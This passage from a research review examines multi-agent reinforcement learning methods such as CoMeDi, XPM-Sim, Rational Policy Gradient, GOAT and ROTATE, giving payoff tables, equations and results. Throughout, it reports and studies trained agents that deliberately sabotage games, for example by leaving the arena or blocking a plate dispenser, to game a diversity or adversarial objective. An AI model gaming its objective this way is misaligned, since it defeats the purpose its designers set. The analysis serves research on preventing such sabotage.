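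| Method | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 | Agent 7 | Agent 8 | Average self-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 100% | 100% | 33% | 50% | 25% | 98% | 65% | 2.12 |
| CoMeDi | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 57% | 30.67 |
| XPM-Sim | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 21.50 |

The paper gives average sabotage rates of 59% for LIPO, 9% for CoMeDi and 1.1% for its own method, XPM-Sim. These averages count the first agent as 0%, although it has no predecessor to sabotage. Without it, the rates are about 67%, 11% and 1.3%, and the methods rank the same.

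The timing of the sabotage is more informative than the averages. LIPO's second agent always left the arena, even though it could have chosen a different checkpoint. CoMeDi's agents began to leave only with the seventh. With four checkpoints and eight agents, CoMeDi may have run out of real differences by then, so that leaving was one of the few remaining ways to lower the cross-play score. The 57% for CoMeDi's eighth agent suggests that mixed-play only weakens the incentive to fail deliberately, although *PopGen* (2026) describes it as preventing such failure.

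XPM-Sim replaces mixed-play with simulation. It takes situations that arose in cross-play and simulates the new agent playing on from there with a copy of itself. CoMeDi switches to self-play once per mixed-play episode, whereas XPM-Sim can start a simulated game from every situation in an episode, so it covers many more of the moments at which an agent might give up. XPM-Sim requires a model of the environment. Where none is available, a related method, XPM-WM, learns one from experience and simulates games in it.

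Leaving the arena is a clear sign of failure, but counting exits does not fully measure sabotage. LIPO's agents had very low self-play scores, so some may have been clumsy rather than hostile. An agent could also avoid its partner while staying inside the boundary, which would not be counted.

The same caution applies to the paper's results in Overcooked. In Cramped Room, XPM-WM's agents served an average of 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play. The paper treats wide gaps like this as evidence of diversity, but sabotage would also produce them. Lauffer and colleagues found that CoMeDi agents in Cramped Room still blocked the plate dispenser.

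It is also unclear how much sabotage in a practice set harms the agent that trains with it. Across five kitchens and partners from all three methods, final agents trained with LIPO's partners served 5.66 dishes on average, compared with 5.11 for CoMeDi and 5.80 for XPM-WM. LIPO's partners were at least as useful as CoMeDi's in this test, although LIPO's partners sabotaged far more often in the particle world. XPM-WM has the advantage of needing a constant number of real games per training step as the set grows, while LIPO and CoMeDi need more.

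### Sabotage without recognition

ADVERSITY, CoMeDi and XPM-Sim all try to stop an agent from profiting by recognising a stranger. Lauffer and colleagues argue that this can't be a complete solution, because sabotage can occur in a game with only one observation, where there is nothing to recognise. One of their examples is a common-payoff game in which each player makes a single choice:

| | Column player chooses C | Column player chooses D | Column player chooses E |
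|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Row player chooses B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose researchers want two different pairs of players. The natural choices are A with C and B with E. Each of these pairs scores 1, but if they swap partners, A with E and B with C both score 0.

Now suppose the first pair's column player switches from C to D. The pair's self-play score falls from 1 to 0.9, and the column player's score with the other pair's row player falls from 0 to −1. Averaged over the two ways of swapping partners, the cross-play score falls from 0 to −0.5. The first pair's objective therefore changes from 1 to $0.9+0.5\alpha$. This is an improvement whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.2, even though D scores lower than C whichever row the partner chooses.

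The column player doesn't need to know who its partner is, because it plays D with everyone, accepting a small loss in self-play for a larger drop in cross-play. The game has no hidden cards for ADVERSITY to reinterpret. It also has no earlier moves for mixed-play to mix, so mixed-play can add at most another round of self-play. Even with that round added, D would score 2.05 and C would score 2 at $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, values that Sarkar and colleagues say generally work reasonably well. Raising $\beta$ above 1.5 would make C score higher in this table, but only by making self-play count for more. D would come out ahead again if it scored 0.99 with A instead of 0.9.

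Lauffer and colleagues make this argument in the appendix, using a version where both pairs have a bad column of this kind. Cross-play minimisation selects both bad columns, which gives a self-play score of 0.9 and a cross-play score of −1.

A rationality constraint would exclude D, because D is not a best response to either row. It wouldn't necessarily exclude a handshake, in which an agent sends a signal that loses no reward and sabotages the game only if its partner doesn't answer. This agent still earns the highest possible reward with a copy of itself, so its policy is a best response to that copy.

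## Requiring the adversary to be rational: Rational Policy Gradient

In a game small enough to write out as a table, a reader can check whether a column is a best response to one of the rows. Overcooked has too many possible policies for that. Lauffer and colleagues therefore define the rationality constraint for games of any size. They call this formulation rationality-preserving policy optimisation, and they propose Rational Policy Gradient, a training method meant to satisfy the constraint.

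### What the constraint allows

Let $O(\pi_v,\pi_a)$ be whatever researchers want the adversary to maximise, such as the negative of the victim's return. The constrained problem is

$$\max_{\pi_a} O(\pi_v,\pi_a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_a \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \ \text{for some } \pi'.$$

Here $\pi'$ is any policy the other player could follow, and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to it. The partner that follows $\pi'$ can be imaginary and need not resemble the victim.

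In the three-column game with the bad column E, suppose the imaginary partner plays A with probability $p'$. The adversary earns $p'$ from C, $1-p'$ from D and −1 from E. C is the best response if $p'$ is above one half, and D is the best response if below. At exactly one half, C and D earn the same, so any mixture of them is a best response. E always earns less than C, so the constraint excludes E and every mixture that contains it.

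The constraint therefore has the same effect as deleting column E. In the only equilibrium, the victim plays each row half the time, which earns it an expected 0.5 against any rational partner.

In a common-payoff game, the imaginary partner's strategy is also a possible reply for the victim. D is a best response to B, and the victim should play B against D. This reply is useful only if $\pi'$ is a competent partner, which the definition does not require. In a zero-sum game, where self-sabotage cannot arise, the constraint makes no difference.

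### Training the imaginary partner

The constraint requires that a suitable partner exist, but no program can check this by searching every policy that a neural network could represent. Rational Policy Gradient avoids the search by training the partner as well. The adversary trains with this partner, called a manipulator, in a separate copy of the game, where it learns only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator learns to behave in ways that teach the adversary habits that hurt the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

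Lauffer and colleagues call the agents they keep "base agents". A victim that is still learning is a base agent too, but it needs no manipulator because it already maximises its own reward.

In Overcooked, an adversary that blocked the plate dispenser would earn no reward with a manipulator that was trying to serve soup, so training would push it to stop. The manipulator can teach the adversary only habits that earn reward when the two train together, such as always walking round the kitchen in the same direction. Such a habit may still be disastrous when the adversary plays with the victim.

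One round of an attack on a frozen victim has five steps:

1. The program makes a temporary copy of the adversary.
2. The copy plays with the manipulator and takes one or more ordinary learning steps towards a higher reward for itself.
3. The updated copy plays with the victim, and the program records the victim's score.
4. The program works out how a change in the manipulator's behaviour would have altered what the copy learned, and so the victim's score. It then updates the manipulator to make that score lower.
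5. The program discards the copy, and the real adversary takes one learning step against the updated manipulator.

The second step is called the lookahead. With a single lookahead step, and with $\theta_v$, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_m$ for the parameters of the victim, adversary and manipulator, the calculation is

$$\theta_a' = \theta_a + \eta_1 \nabla_{\theta_a} U_a(\theta_m,\theta_a),$$

$$\theta_m \leftarrow \theta_m + \eta_2 \nabla_{\theta_m} O(\theta_v,\theta_a'),$$

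where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set the size of the steps. The manipulator never plays with the victim, so its parameters affect $O$ only through $\theta_a'$. If the program treated the adversary as fixed, the manipulator's gradient would be zero and it would have nothing to learn from.

### Learning through another agent's learning

The three-column game is small enough to follow this calculation by hand. Leave out E for the moment, and let $q$ be the probability that the adversary plays D and $m$ the probability that the manipulator plays A. In practice with the manipulator, the adversary earns $m(1-q)+(1-m)q$ on average. The slope of this with respect to $q$ is $1-2m$, so one learning step gives

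$$q' = q + \eta_1(1-2m).$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.5 and $\eta_1$ is 0.1. If the manipulator always plays B, the adversary moves to $q'=0.6$, and a victim that always plays A scores $1-q'=0.4$. If the manipulator always plays A, the adversary moves to $q'=0.4$, and the same victim scores 0.6. The manipulator therefore learns to play B, and the adversary, trying only to do well with the manipulator, learns to play D.

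With E back in the game, the adversary gets −1 for playing it whichever row the manipulator chooses. Every learning step therefore makes the adversary less likely to play E, and the manipulator has no way to teach the adversary to play it.

This technique is a form of opponent shaping. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the environment, including the other players, as fixed. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that opponent-shaping methods instead assume the other players are learning and try to influence how they learn. Lauffer and colleagues believe they were the first to use opponent shaping in adversarial training.

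In larger games, the program has to estimate these gradients from sampled play. The usual formula for a policy update correctly estimates how an agent should change, but it omits how the manipulator's actions affected that change. Rational Policy Gradient uses an existing technique, Loaded DiCE, to preserve this dependence. The estimates are correct on average but very noisy, so each update needs a large batch of games.

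Taking more lookahead steps makes training more stable. In the three-column game, the victim and the adversary can cycle indefinitely, with the victim moving to B, the adversary to C, the victim back to A and the adversary back to D. A manipulator that looks only one step ahead keeps this cycle going. With enough steps, the manipulator could account for how the victim would respond, and the victim settled on an equal mixture of A and B. In rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar cycle, play stabilized only with more than about eight lookahead steps.

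### Practice with the real partner

Training the adversary only with its manipulator creates a new problem, because the manipulator could lower the victim's score without teaching the adversary any coherent strategy. A neural network can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those it has practised, and the victim may create many such situations. The manipulator could therefore do this by ensuring that the adversary never practises anything like a game with the victim.

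Lauffer and colleagues therefore mix in some practice with the partners the adversary will meet in the evaluation, which they call partner-play regularisation. If $\epsilon$ is the weight of this practice, the adversary maximises

$$(1-\epsilon)\,U_a(\pi_m,\pi_a) + \epsilon\,U_a(\pi_v,\pi_a).$$

In a cooperative game, the second term, partner-play, trains the adversary to help the victim. This gives the adversary experience of the victim but also works directly against the manipulator. When training a diverse set of agents, the researchers found that weights of 0.05 to 0.1 were better for producing real differences between the agents, while weights of 0.1 to 0.2 were better for making them robust. Larger weights completely removed the manipulator's influence. The small matrix games needed no partner-play, and the weight was 0.15 in STORM and 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi.

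The step sizes also had to be adjusted for each game. The manipulator often had to learn much faster than the adversary to have any influence on it. Its step size was 80 times the adversary's in STORM and 5 times in Overcooked, but half the adversary's in Hanabi. Adapting a method with this many settings to a new game may take some work.

### Different strategies without sabotage

Researchers can add the constraint to other adversarial objectives. Lauffer and colleagues combine it with cross-play minimisation to produce a varied set of agents. Each agent trains only for reward, while its own manipulator steers it towards strategies that clash with those of the other agents. The cross-play score has a weight of 0.25, and all the agents train at the same time.

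Two agents trained this way in the original version of STORM, where players can see each other when they are close. After about 10,000 episodes, the manipulators had led one agent to collect red coins and the other green. The cross-play score fell but never reached zero. When the two agents met, each first picked up a coin of its usual colour. Once the mismatch became clear, they switched to a matching coin, which still earned part of the reward. CoMeDi's agents, by contrast, soon reached a cross-play score of zero.

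A score of zero might only mean that CoMeDi had found two incompatible strategies. A modified grid made sabotage easier to identify by penalizing both players 0.1 points per step whenever either stood in the top-left corner. Collecting coins never requires staying there, so a player that lingers is almost certainly trying to lower the score. CoMeDi's agents quickly learned to stay in the corner in cross-play and ended with a large negative score. The constrained agents avoided it both with their own copies and with each other.

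The penalty became an incentive because both players shared it. CoMeDi rewards a low cross-play score with weight $\alpha$, so each step in the corner raised the new agent's objective by $0.1\alpha$. The constrained agents trained only to maximize their own reward, which each step in the corner reduced.

CoMeDi's mixed-play should have worked against this, but its effect depends on its weight, as it did in Balance Beam. The STORM result is clear evidence that CoMeDi can fail to prevent sabotage, but it doesn't show that CoMeDi would fail at every weight.

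### Is there only one way to share a small kitchen?

In Cramped Room, the Overcooked kitchen where CoMeDi's agents blocked the plate dispenser, the difference in scores was extreme:

| Training method | Score with own copy | Score with the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-play minimisation | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Cross-play minimisation with the rationality constraint | 240 | 240 |

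The constrained method failed completely by the usual measure of diversity, a large gap between self-play and cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues interpret the result differently, because the gaps in the other two rows came from agents standing in front of the plates and so don't measure differences in how agents cook. They conclude that the kitchen contains very little real diversity, and that agents score badly together there only if their training rewards sabotage. They also cite earlier work, in which Lauffer was involved, showing that good play in Overcooked needs only trivial coordination.

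The paper's own attack on a frozen victim in the same kitchen makes this conclusion doubtful. The victim had trained by self-play and scored 240 with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a constrained adversary. It had learned to move clockwise around its partner, and the adversary had learned to move anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way and they served almost no soup. If the adversary really is rational, there are at least two sensible ways to move around this small kitchen that hardly work together.

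The constrained diversity method's objective favors such a pair. If each agent scores 240 with its own copy and nearly zero with the other, each agent's part of the objective is about 240. If the two agents also score 240 together, each part is only $240 - 0.25\times240 = 180$. So if an anticlockwise cook can score as well with its own copy as a clockwise cook can, training missed a solution that scores higher on the objective.

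Partner-play is a likely explanation. The two agents regularly practiced together with the shared score as their reward, so they may have learned to cope with either direction. If so, the cross-play score of 240 shows that training made the agents adaptable, and it is weak evidence that the kitchen has only one convention.

The standoff is less clearly rational than the choice of direction. Moving anticlockwise is a good response to a partner that does the same, but a sensible cook who was blocked for several seconds would probably step aside. The constraint does not require stepping aside if such a blockage never occurs in play with the manipulator.

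The published score also makes the attack look more reliable than it was. In an earlier preprint, Lauffer and colleagues report that the attack found a weakness in only two of five training runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1. The final paper gives only the 4.6, and their project page gives the victim's score as zero. The videos of the anticlockwise cook are still evidence, since one reproducible failure is enough to establish a weakness. But a developer who ran the attack once and found nothing could conclude little from that result.

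### Playing with unfamiliar agents

If the constrained agents are as adaptable as this suggests, they should also do well with agents trained by other methods. Lauffer and colleagues tested this in four Overcooked kitchens and two reduced versions of Hanabi. They ran each method five times from different random starting points, or seeds, and paired the resulting agents for 1,000 games per pair.

The comparison included plain cross-play minimisation and two versions of self-play that used entropy bonuses weighted at 0.01 and 0.05. An entropy bonus rewards an agent for not settling on one action too early. A high bonus often led all five self-play agents to the same strategy, so they played well together but still tended to fail with other partners.

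In a kitchen called Forced Coordination, one cook passes onions and the other picks them up. The two groups of self-play agents were completely incompatible in this kitchen. Constrained agents in the receiving role did almost perfectly with any partner because they could adapt to different ways of passing, while the other agents could each handle only one. The results depended on who had which role because an adaptable cook that passes the onions can't help much if its partner looks for them in only one place.

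Self-play did badly in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens that allow several good strategies. Constrained agents trained separately scored much higher when they played together, and their scores rarely fell close to zero. In Hanabi the advantage was smaller. According to Lauffer and colleagues' project page, the constrained agents' scores were comparable to or better than those of the other methods.

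The Hanabi games used only three colours and three ranks, or four of each, instead of the standard five. The agents also had no memory of earlier turns, which rules out many of the conventions that make the full game difficult. Self-play with the high entropy bonus did surprisingly well in these versions, and the researchers suggest both simplifications as possible reasons. The results are therefore weak evidence about full Hanabi, where the ADVERSITY paper reported sabotage.

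Average scores between seeds of the same method are also a limited test, because agents that share code and settings may learn the same habits. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this by testing how robust coordination methods are to implementation details. The pairings between different methods in Overcooked are better evidence, especially those in Forced Coordination. But all the partners were trained agents, whereas Sarkar and colleagues tested CoMeDi with people.

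The usual next step, according to *ConventionPlay* (2026), is to train a final agent with the whole set. Lauffer and colleagues instead tested the set's members directly, so their results don't show how useful constrained agents would be as practice partners, which was the purpose of CoMeDi's set of eight.

### Attacks in the coin game

The most detailed test of the constraint as a way to find weaknesses used the version of STORM in which the players can't see each other's positions. The plain attack had scored zero against all seven victims by collecting no coins. The researchers repeated the test with two constrained attacks.

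The simple constrained attack minimises the victim's score. The constrained regret attack adds an antagonist, like the one in PAIRED, that learns to play with the adversary. The adversary's manipulator tries to maximise the antagonist's score minus the victim's, which rewards an adversary that another agent can work with but the victim can't.

| How the victim trained | Score at the end of training | Plain attack | Simple constrained attack | Constrained regret attack |
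|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Cross-play minimisation | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cross-play minimisation, constrained | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a plain adversary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against a constrained adversary | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED, constrained | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play victim looked almost perfectly robust under the simple constrained attack, where it scored 0.96. The regret attack cut its score to 0.16, so the victim already had a serious weakness, presumably a strong preference for one colour of coin.

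The simple attack must have missed the weakness because its search failed, not because its adversary had to be rational. The regret attack's adversary had to be rational in the same sense, so the simple attack could have found it too. The simple attack also aimed more directly at lowering the victim's score, so perfect training would have pushed that score to 0.16 or below. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the simple attack finds weaknesses inconsistently in this game, while the regret version finds them consistently.

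The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the antagonist may make the search easier. Suppose the victim collects only red coins. To hurt it, the manipulator has to move the adversary all the way from collecting red coins to collecting green ones. If the antagonist also learns to collect green coins, the manipulator gets an additional reward for moving the adversary in that direction, which it doesn't get in the simple attack.

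These results change the ranking of the victims. If each victim is ranked by the worse of its two scores under constrained attack, the one trained with constrained PAIRED comes first with 0.84, followed by the one trained against a constrained adversary with 0.72. Constrained cross-play minimisation reached only 0.25, not much better than self-play. Yet the project page by Lauffer and colleagues presents constrained cross-play minimisation as the main method for training robust agents.

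That method looks better in the Overcooked results, perhaps because of the difference in what agents can observe. In the original STORM, its agents recovered from a mismatch by watching their partner and changing colour, which they can't do when the partner's position is hidden. An agent trained directly against an adversary may rely less on adapting because it may learn a strategy that is safer from the start.

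Even the regret attack did not always find the worst partner. The victim that trained against a constrained adversary scored 0.65 by the end of training, but 0.72 and 0.88 in the later attacks. If the 0.65 is its score with the adversary it trained against, both attacks found partners that were easier to play with. A score under attack is therefore an upper limit on the victim's worst-case score, which can be much lower.

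### Uncertain rationality and slow training

The method does not formally guarantee that an adversary will end up rational. The constraint requires a best response, but the adversary only takes learning steps towards one while the manipulator keeps changing. In the preprint, Lauffer and colleagues call the method "only an approximate solution" to the constrained problem. They also found that poor settings could make the manipulator's policy collapse and earn very little reward. This is serious because an adversary that earns almost nothing whatever it does learns little from its own reward.

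However, researchers could test whether a finished adversary is rational by freezing its manipulator, training a fresh agent with that manipulator, and checking whether the fresh agent gets more reward than the adversary. If it gets much more, that would prove the adversary is not a best response to the manipulator. A small difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the fresh agent might also have learned badly.

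Training also takes longer. In the experiments, cross-play minimisation with two agents took about twice as long as training one agent, and adding the manipulators tripled that to about six times as long. Lauffer and colleagues expect the slowdown to grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents, not the size of the game. Each run took between a minute and 24 hours on one graphics card. But the neural networks were very small, with two layers of 64 units in every game except Hanabi, and noise in the gradients may become a bigger obstacle in harder games.

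The researchers also avoided PPO, the algorithm that Gleave and colleagues had used against the robots. They worried that the clipping PPO uses to limit each update would interfere with gradients that pass through the update. They used a simpler algorithm and left more sophisticated ones for later work.

Some newer work on opponent shaping avoids these gradients. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* uses Advantage Alignment, a method that works with PPO. An agent's advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. The method adds a term to the advantage that favours actions good for another player when the agent has been doing better than expected, and disfavours them when it has been doing worse. This can influence the other player's behaviour without calculating how that player's parameters will change. The method would need some adaptation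 for Rational Policy Gradient, because the manipulator influences the adversary in one game and receives its result from another.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) avoids gradients through learning in a different way. Its agents train with many different partners, so they learn to infer a partner's policy and adapt to it within a single episode. Other agents can then influence them through play alone. The experiments produced robust cooperation, but they did not test whether a manipulator could use the same approach to steer an adversary towards a victim's weaknesses.

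*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that keeps the gradients but calculates how an agent's actions will change another player's beliefs rather than its policy. The method improved behaviour in some controlled games, but in more complex games with hidden roles, the results were sensitive to the scale of the gradients and to the quality of the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward. Rational Policy Gradient may be similarly sensitive because it also relies on critics, with a separate one for each pair of agents that play together.

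No independent replication of Rational Policy Gradient seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Lauffer presented the method that June in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), and the talk summary makes the same claims as the paper. So the evidence that the method works still comes from the team that developed it, and from small games where sabotage is easy to recognise.

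## Adversarial partners limited by human-like play or by regret

Rational Policy Gradient keeps an adversary rational by controlling what it learns from. Two other methods from 2025 limit the adversary differently. GOAT lets it choose only among partners that a model of past cooperation can imitate. ROTATE rewards it both for the victim's regret and for remaining a partner that somebody could work with. Both methods are for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met, so the victim is an agent that is still learning to be a good teammate.

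### Choosing partners from a frozen model

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) start with a population of Overcooked agents trained to behave in varied ways. They record 100,000 games between pairs of these agents and use the recordings to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a game into a list of 16 numbers. The decoder takes such a list and the game so far, and predicts a player's next action. A penalty during training keeps the lists close to a bell-shaped distribution, so that new lists drawn from it also produce sensible play.

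The researchers then freeze the decoder and start the adversarial training. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary, a small network, receives a random list of 16 numbers and turns it into a new list.
2. The decoder uses the new list to play as a partner, once with a copy of itself and once with the victim.
3. The program subtracts the score with the victim from the score with the copy, which gives an estimate of regret.
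4. The adversary learns to raise this estimate, and the victim learns to lower it.

The adversary makes one choice per game and never controls the partner's individual actions, so it can't learn to block the plate dispenser unless some list already makes the decoder do so. Chaudhary and colleagues say that a model trained only on cooperative play is incapable of sabotage by design.

Their own ablation suggests that this is too strong. When they rewarded the adversary only for lowering the victim's score, it kept returning to one small region of lists, and one of the partners it found there stood still in a corner. The recordings may have included similar behaviour, since agents that didn't train together sometimes get stuck. Regret removes the reward for choosing such a partner, as it does for choosing unsolvable mazes.

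An agent that uses a handshake to cooperate with its copy and give up on strangers could still get past both limits. The decoder uses the game's history, so it could imitate such an agent if the recordings contained one. This is unlikely in Overcooked, because the population there was not rewarded for failing with strangers. But for a small matrix game, Chaudhary and colleagues trained the model on agents made with CoMeDi. Doing the same in Overcooked could teach the model the blocking that Lauffer and colleagues found in CoMeDi's agents.

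### GOAT with people

Forty people recruited online each played six rounds of Overcooked, with a different agent each time. The researchers used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter, where the cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method, GAMMA. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's score was not significantly different from that of GAMMA or of an agent trained directly with the population. The researchers suspect that all three were close to the highest possible score.

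GAMMA uses the same kind of model, built from the same kind of population, but picks its lists at random, so the 38% improvement over GAMMA probably comes from the adversary's choices. The reported statistics are harder to trust because one p-value is about $10^{-180}$, which is implausible for a study of 40 people. The tests may have treated many related measurements from the same person as independent.

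The adversary's choices during training also fit this explanation. It began with lists from across the distribution, then concentrated on one region, and later moved to another, presumably once the victim had adapted. Victims trained this way did better with a simulated human partner than victims trained against the score-minimising adversary.

### Partners missing from the model

GOAT's partners are "human-like" only in a loose sense, because the model learned from simulated agents. If people use a strategy that none of those agents used, the adversary probably can't find it, even if the victim would do badly against it. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on having enough data, because a model trained on too little will overfit to a few examples.

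The modelling step may also lose part of the population's behaviour. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) compares two methods based on generative models, GAMMA and TALENTS, with an agent trained directly on the population. TALENTS did best in most kitchens, but in Forced Coordination the directly trained agent beat both. The comparison didn't include GOAT.

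GOAT can overlook some partners that the model contains, because it uses a partner's score with a copy of itself in place of the best achievable score. A cook who only passes onions scores nothing with a copy that does the same, so the estimated regret can't be positive. A partner who did the rest of the cooking might do very well with this cook, and the victim might not know how to do that.

### Why regret at the start still permits sabotage

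In *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025), the adversary is the victim's partner and can learn any behaviour, so only its objective discourages sabotage. In each round, the program freezes the victim and trains a new adversary together with a "best partner", an agent that learns to score as highly as possible with that adversary. The adversary's regret reward is the best partner's score minus the victim's. The program then adds the adversary to a stored collection of earlier ones, and the victim practises with partners drawn at random from that collection.

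Maximising regret alone can favour a bad partner. In one of the paper's examples, action X gives both players 5 whatever the victim does, while Y gives them 1 if the victim plays A and 0 if it plays B. X causes no regret, while Y causes a regret of $1-p$ against a victim that plays A with probability $p$. The adversary therefore chooses Y and gives up at least 4 points.

One remedy is to add the best partner's score to the objective, with a weight $\lambda$. X is then worth $5\lambda$ and Y is worth $1-p+\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 0.25 makes X the better choice. This works in a game with a single move, but in a longer game the adversary can sabotage only in situations that the best partner never reaches.

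Suppose the victim takes an unusual route partway through a game, after the pair has earned 2 points. The adversary can keep cooperating or stop working. The scores below are illustrative.

| | Adversary keeps cooperating | Adversary stops |
|---|---|---|
| Best partner's score for the whole game | 10 | 10 |
| Victim's score for the whole game | 7 | 2 |
| Regret from the start | 3 | 8 |
| Best partner's further score if it took over at that point | 8 | 0 |
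| Victim's further score from that point | 5 | 0 |
| Regret from that point | 3 | 0 |

When regret is measured from the start, stopping raises it from 3 to 8. Adding a reward for the best partner's score doesn't help, because the best partner never takes the unusual route and earns 10 either way.

ROTATE therefore also measures regret from the middle of games. It saves situations that arose in cross-play with the victim and has the best partner continue from them. It also puts the victim into situations that arose when the adversary played with its best partner. If $B(s)$ and $V(s)$ are the scores that the best partner and the victim can earn with the adversary from situation $s$, the adversary maximises

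$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{cross}}[B-V]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}[B-V]+\lambda_1\mathbb{E}_{\text{cross}}[B]+\lambda_2\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}[B],$$

where "cross" averages over situations reached with the victim and "best" over those reached with the best partner.

If the start is the only "best" situation in the example and the point where the victim strays is the only "cross" situation, the two regrets add up to 6 when the adversary cooperates and 8 when it stops. Measuring regret in both places therefore doesn't by itself make cooperation the better choice. But stopping also loses $8\lambda_1$, because the best partner can no longer earn anything from that point, so cooperation is better once $\lambda_1$ exceeds 0.25.

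Wang, Nativi and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well a suitable partner could do with an adversary that maximises this objective. The limit rises with the two weights, but it applies to an average over situations, so it doesn't rule out sabotage in rare ones.

The rationality constraint in Rational Policy Gradient allows some behaviour that ROTATE's objective penalises. One of the paper's examples is a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that shuts down for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. If it otherwise cooks perfectly, it is a best response to a partner that keeps its distance, so the constraint allows it. ROTATE's objective penalises the shutdown because no partner can cook in the blocked kitchen. Conversely, ROTATE accepts a slightly slow cook, which the constraint rules out because it isn't a best response to any partner. Rational Policy Gradient also uses the chef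 to argue that behaviour alone doesn't identify sabotage, since a designer could have added the shutdown for safety.

### ROTATE's results and ablations

The researchers tested the trained victims with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task, in five Overcooked kitchens and in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game about collecting apples. They adapted PAIRED to train a partner instead of a maze designer. The table shows the percentage of apples collected in foraging and average scores in the kitchens, where each dish is worth 20 points.

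| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Plain adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5% | 85.8% | 63.8% | 19.0% |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

ROTATE did best in five of the six tasks, though CoMeDi came close in the last two. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything needed to make soup alone. Practising with a saboteur there can teach the victim to manage without help, which is a good strategy in that task.

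The evaluation included no human players. With simulated partners that imitate recorded human games, ROTATE and CoMeDi scored about the same in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, Asymmetric Advantages, ROTATE reached 70% of the score the simulated human gets when paired with a copy of itself, and CoMeDi reached 43%.

The clearest evidence about sabotage comes from a small game of up to five rounds. The players earn 1 if they both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if one chooses H and the other T. If either chooses S, both lose 1 and the game ends. The researchers checked how likely the adversary was to play S in each of the 341 situations where a player might have to choose.

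With regret measured only from the start and no reward for competence, the adversary was almost certain to play S in more than a third of the situations. Adding the best partner's score with a weight of 5 still left the average probability of playing S at 0.21. With ROTATE's objective, $\lambda_1=3$ brought that probability to zero even when $\lambda_2$ was zero, while $\lambda_2=5$ alone left it at 0.08.

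The difference was less clear in the larger tasks. ROTATE beat the version that used only regret from the start in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. But rewarding competence from the start narrowed the gap in four of the six tasks, so checking later situations may matter less in these games than in a game built to reward late sabotage. Replacing ROTATE's mid-game checks with CoMeDi's mixed-play lowered scores in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, as did removing the stored collection of adversaries. Each comparison used only three training runs.

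More cooperative adversaries weren't always better training partners. High competence weights worked best in Level-Based Foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, while intermediate weights worked best in the other three kitchens.

The researchers also looked for handshakes by making the best partner act randomly some of the time. If cooperation depended on a signal, the score should collapse once random actions disrupted that signal. In Counter Circuit, the score fell gradually, from 140.6 with no random actions to 116.8 with 40% and 83.5 with 60%. Recordings from the same kitchen showed seven recognisable ways of dividing the work and no blocking. In Level-Based Foraging, 2 of the 30 adversaries stood idle, so the objective doesn't guarantee a competent partner when training fails.

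### When the best partner isn't the best

The accuracy of ROTATE's regret estimate depends on how well its best partner plays. If that partner hasn't learned to work with an unusual but sensible adversary, the estimate is too low, and the adversary has less incentive to keep playing that way. The victim may then never practise with partners who play that way.

To check the estimates, Wang, Nativi and colleagues trained new partners for five adversaries in each of two tasks, with twice as much training as the originals. In Counter Circuit, the new partners scored only 0.9 points more on average, which the researchers take as a sign that the original estimates weren't systematically too low. But individual scores differed widely, with one new partner scoring 23.4 points more than the original and another 29.1 points less. A true best response would score at least as much as the better of the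 two, so both sets of partners sometimes fell well short of it. The highest estimated regret in each round was only about 25 to 50 points, so errors of this size could easily change which behaviour the adversary learns.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round. True regret can't be negative, because the victim's own policy is one of the policies the best partner could have learned. The researchers attribute this partly to too little training in each round. ROTATE trains both the adversary and its best partner from scratch in every round, so training them for longer takes a lot of extra computation.

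### Practice partners without an adversary

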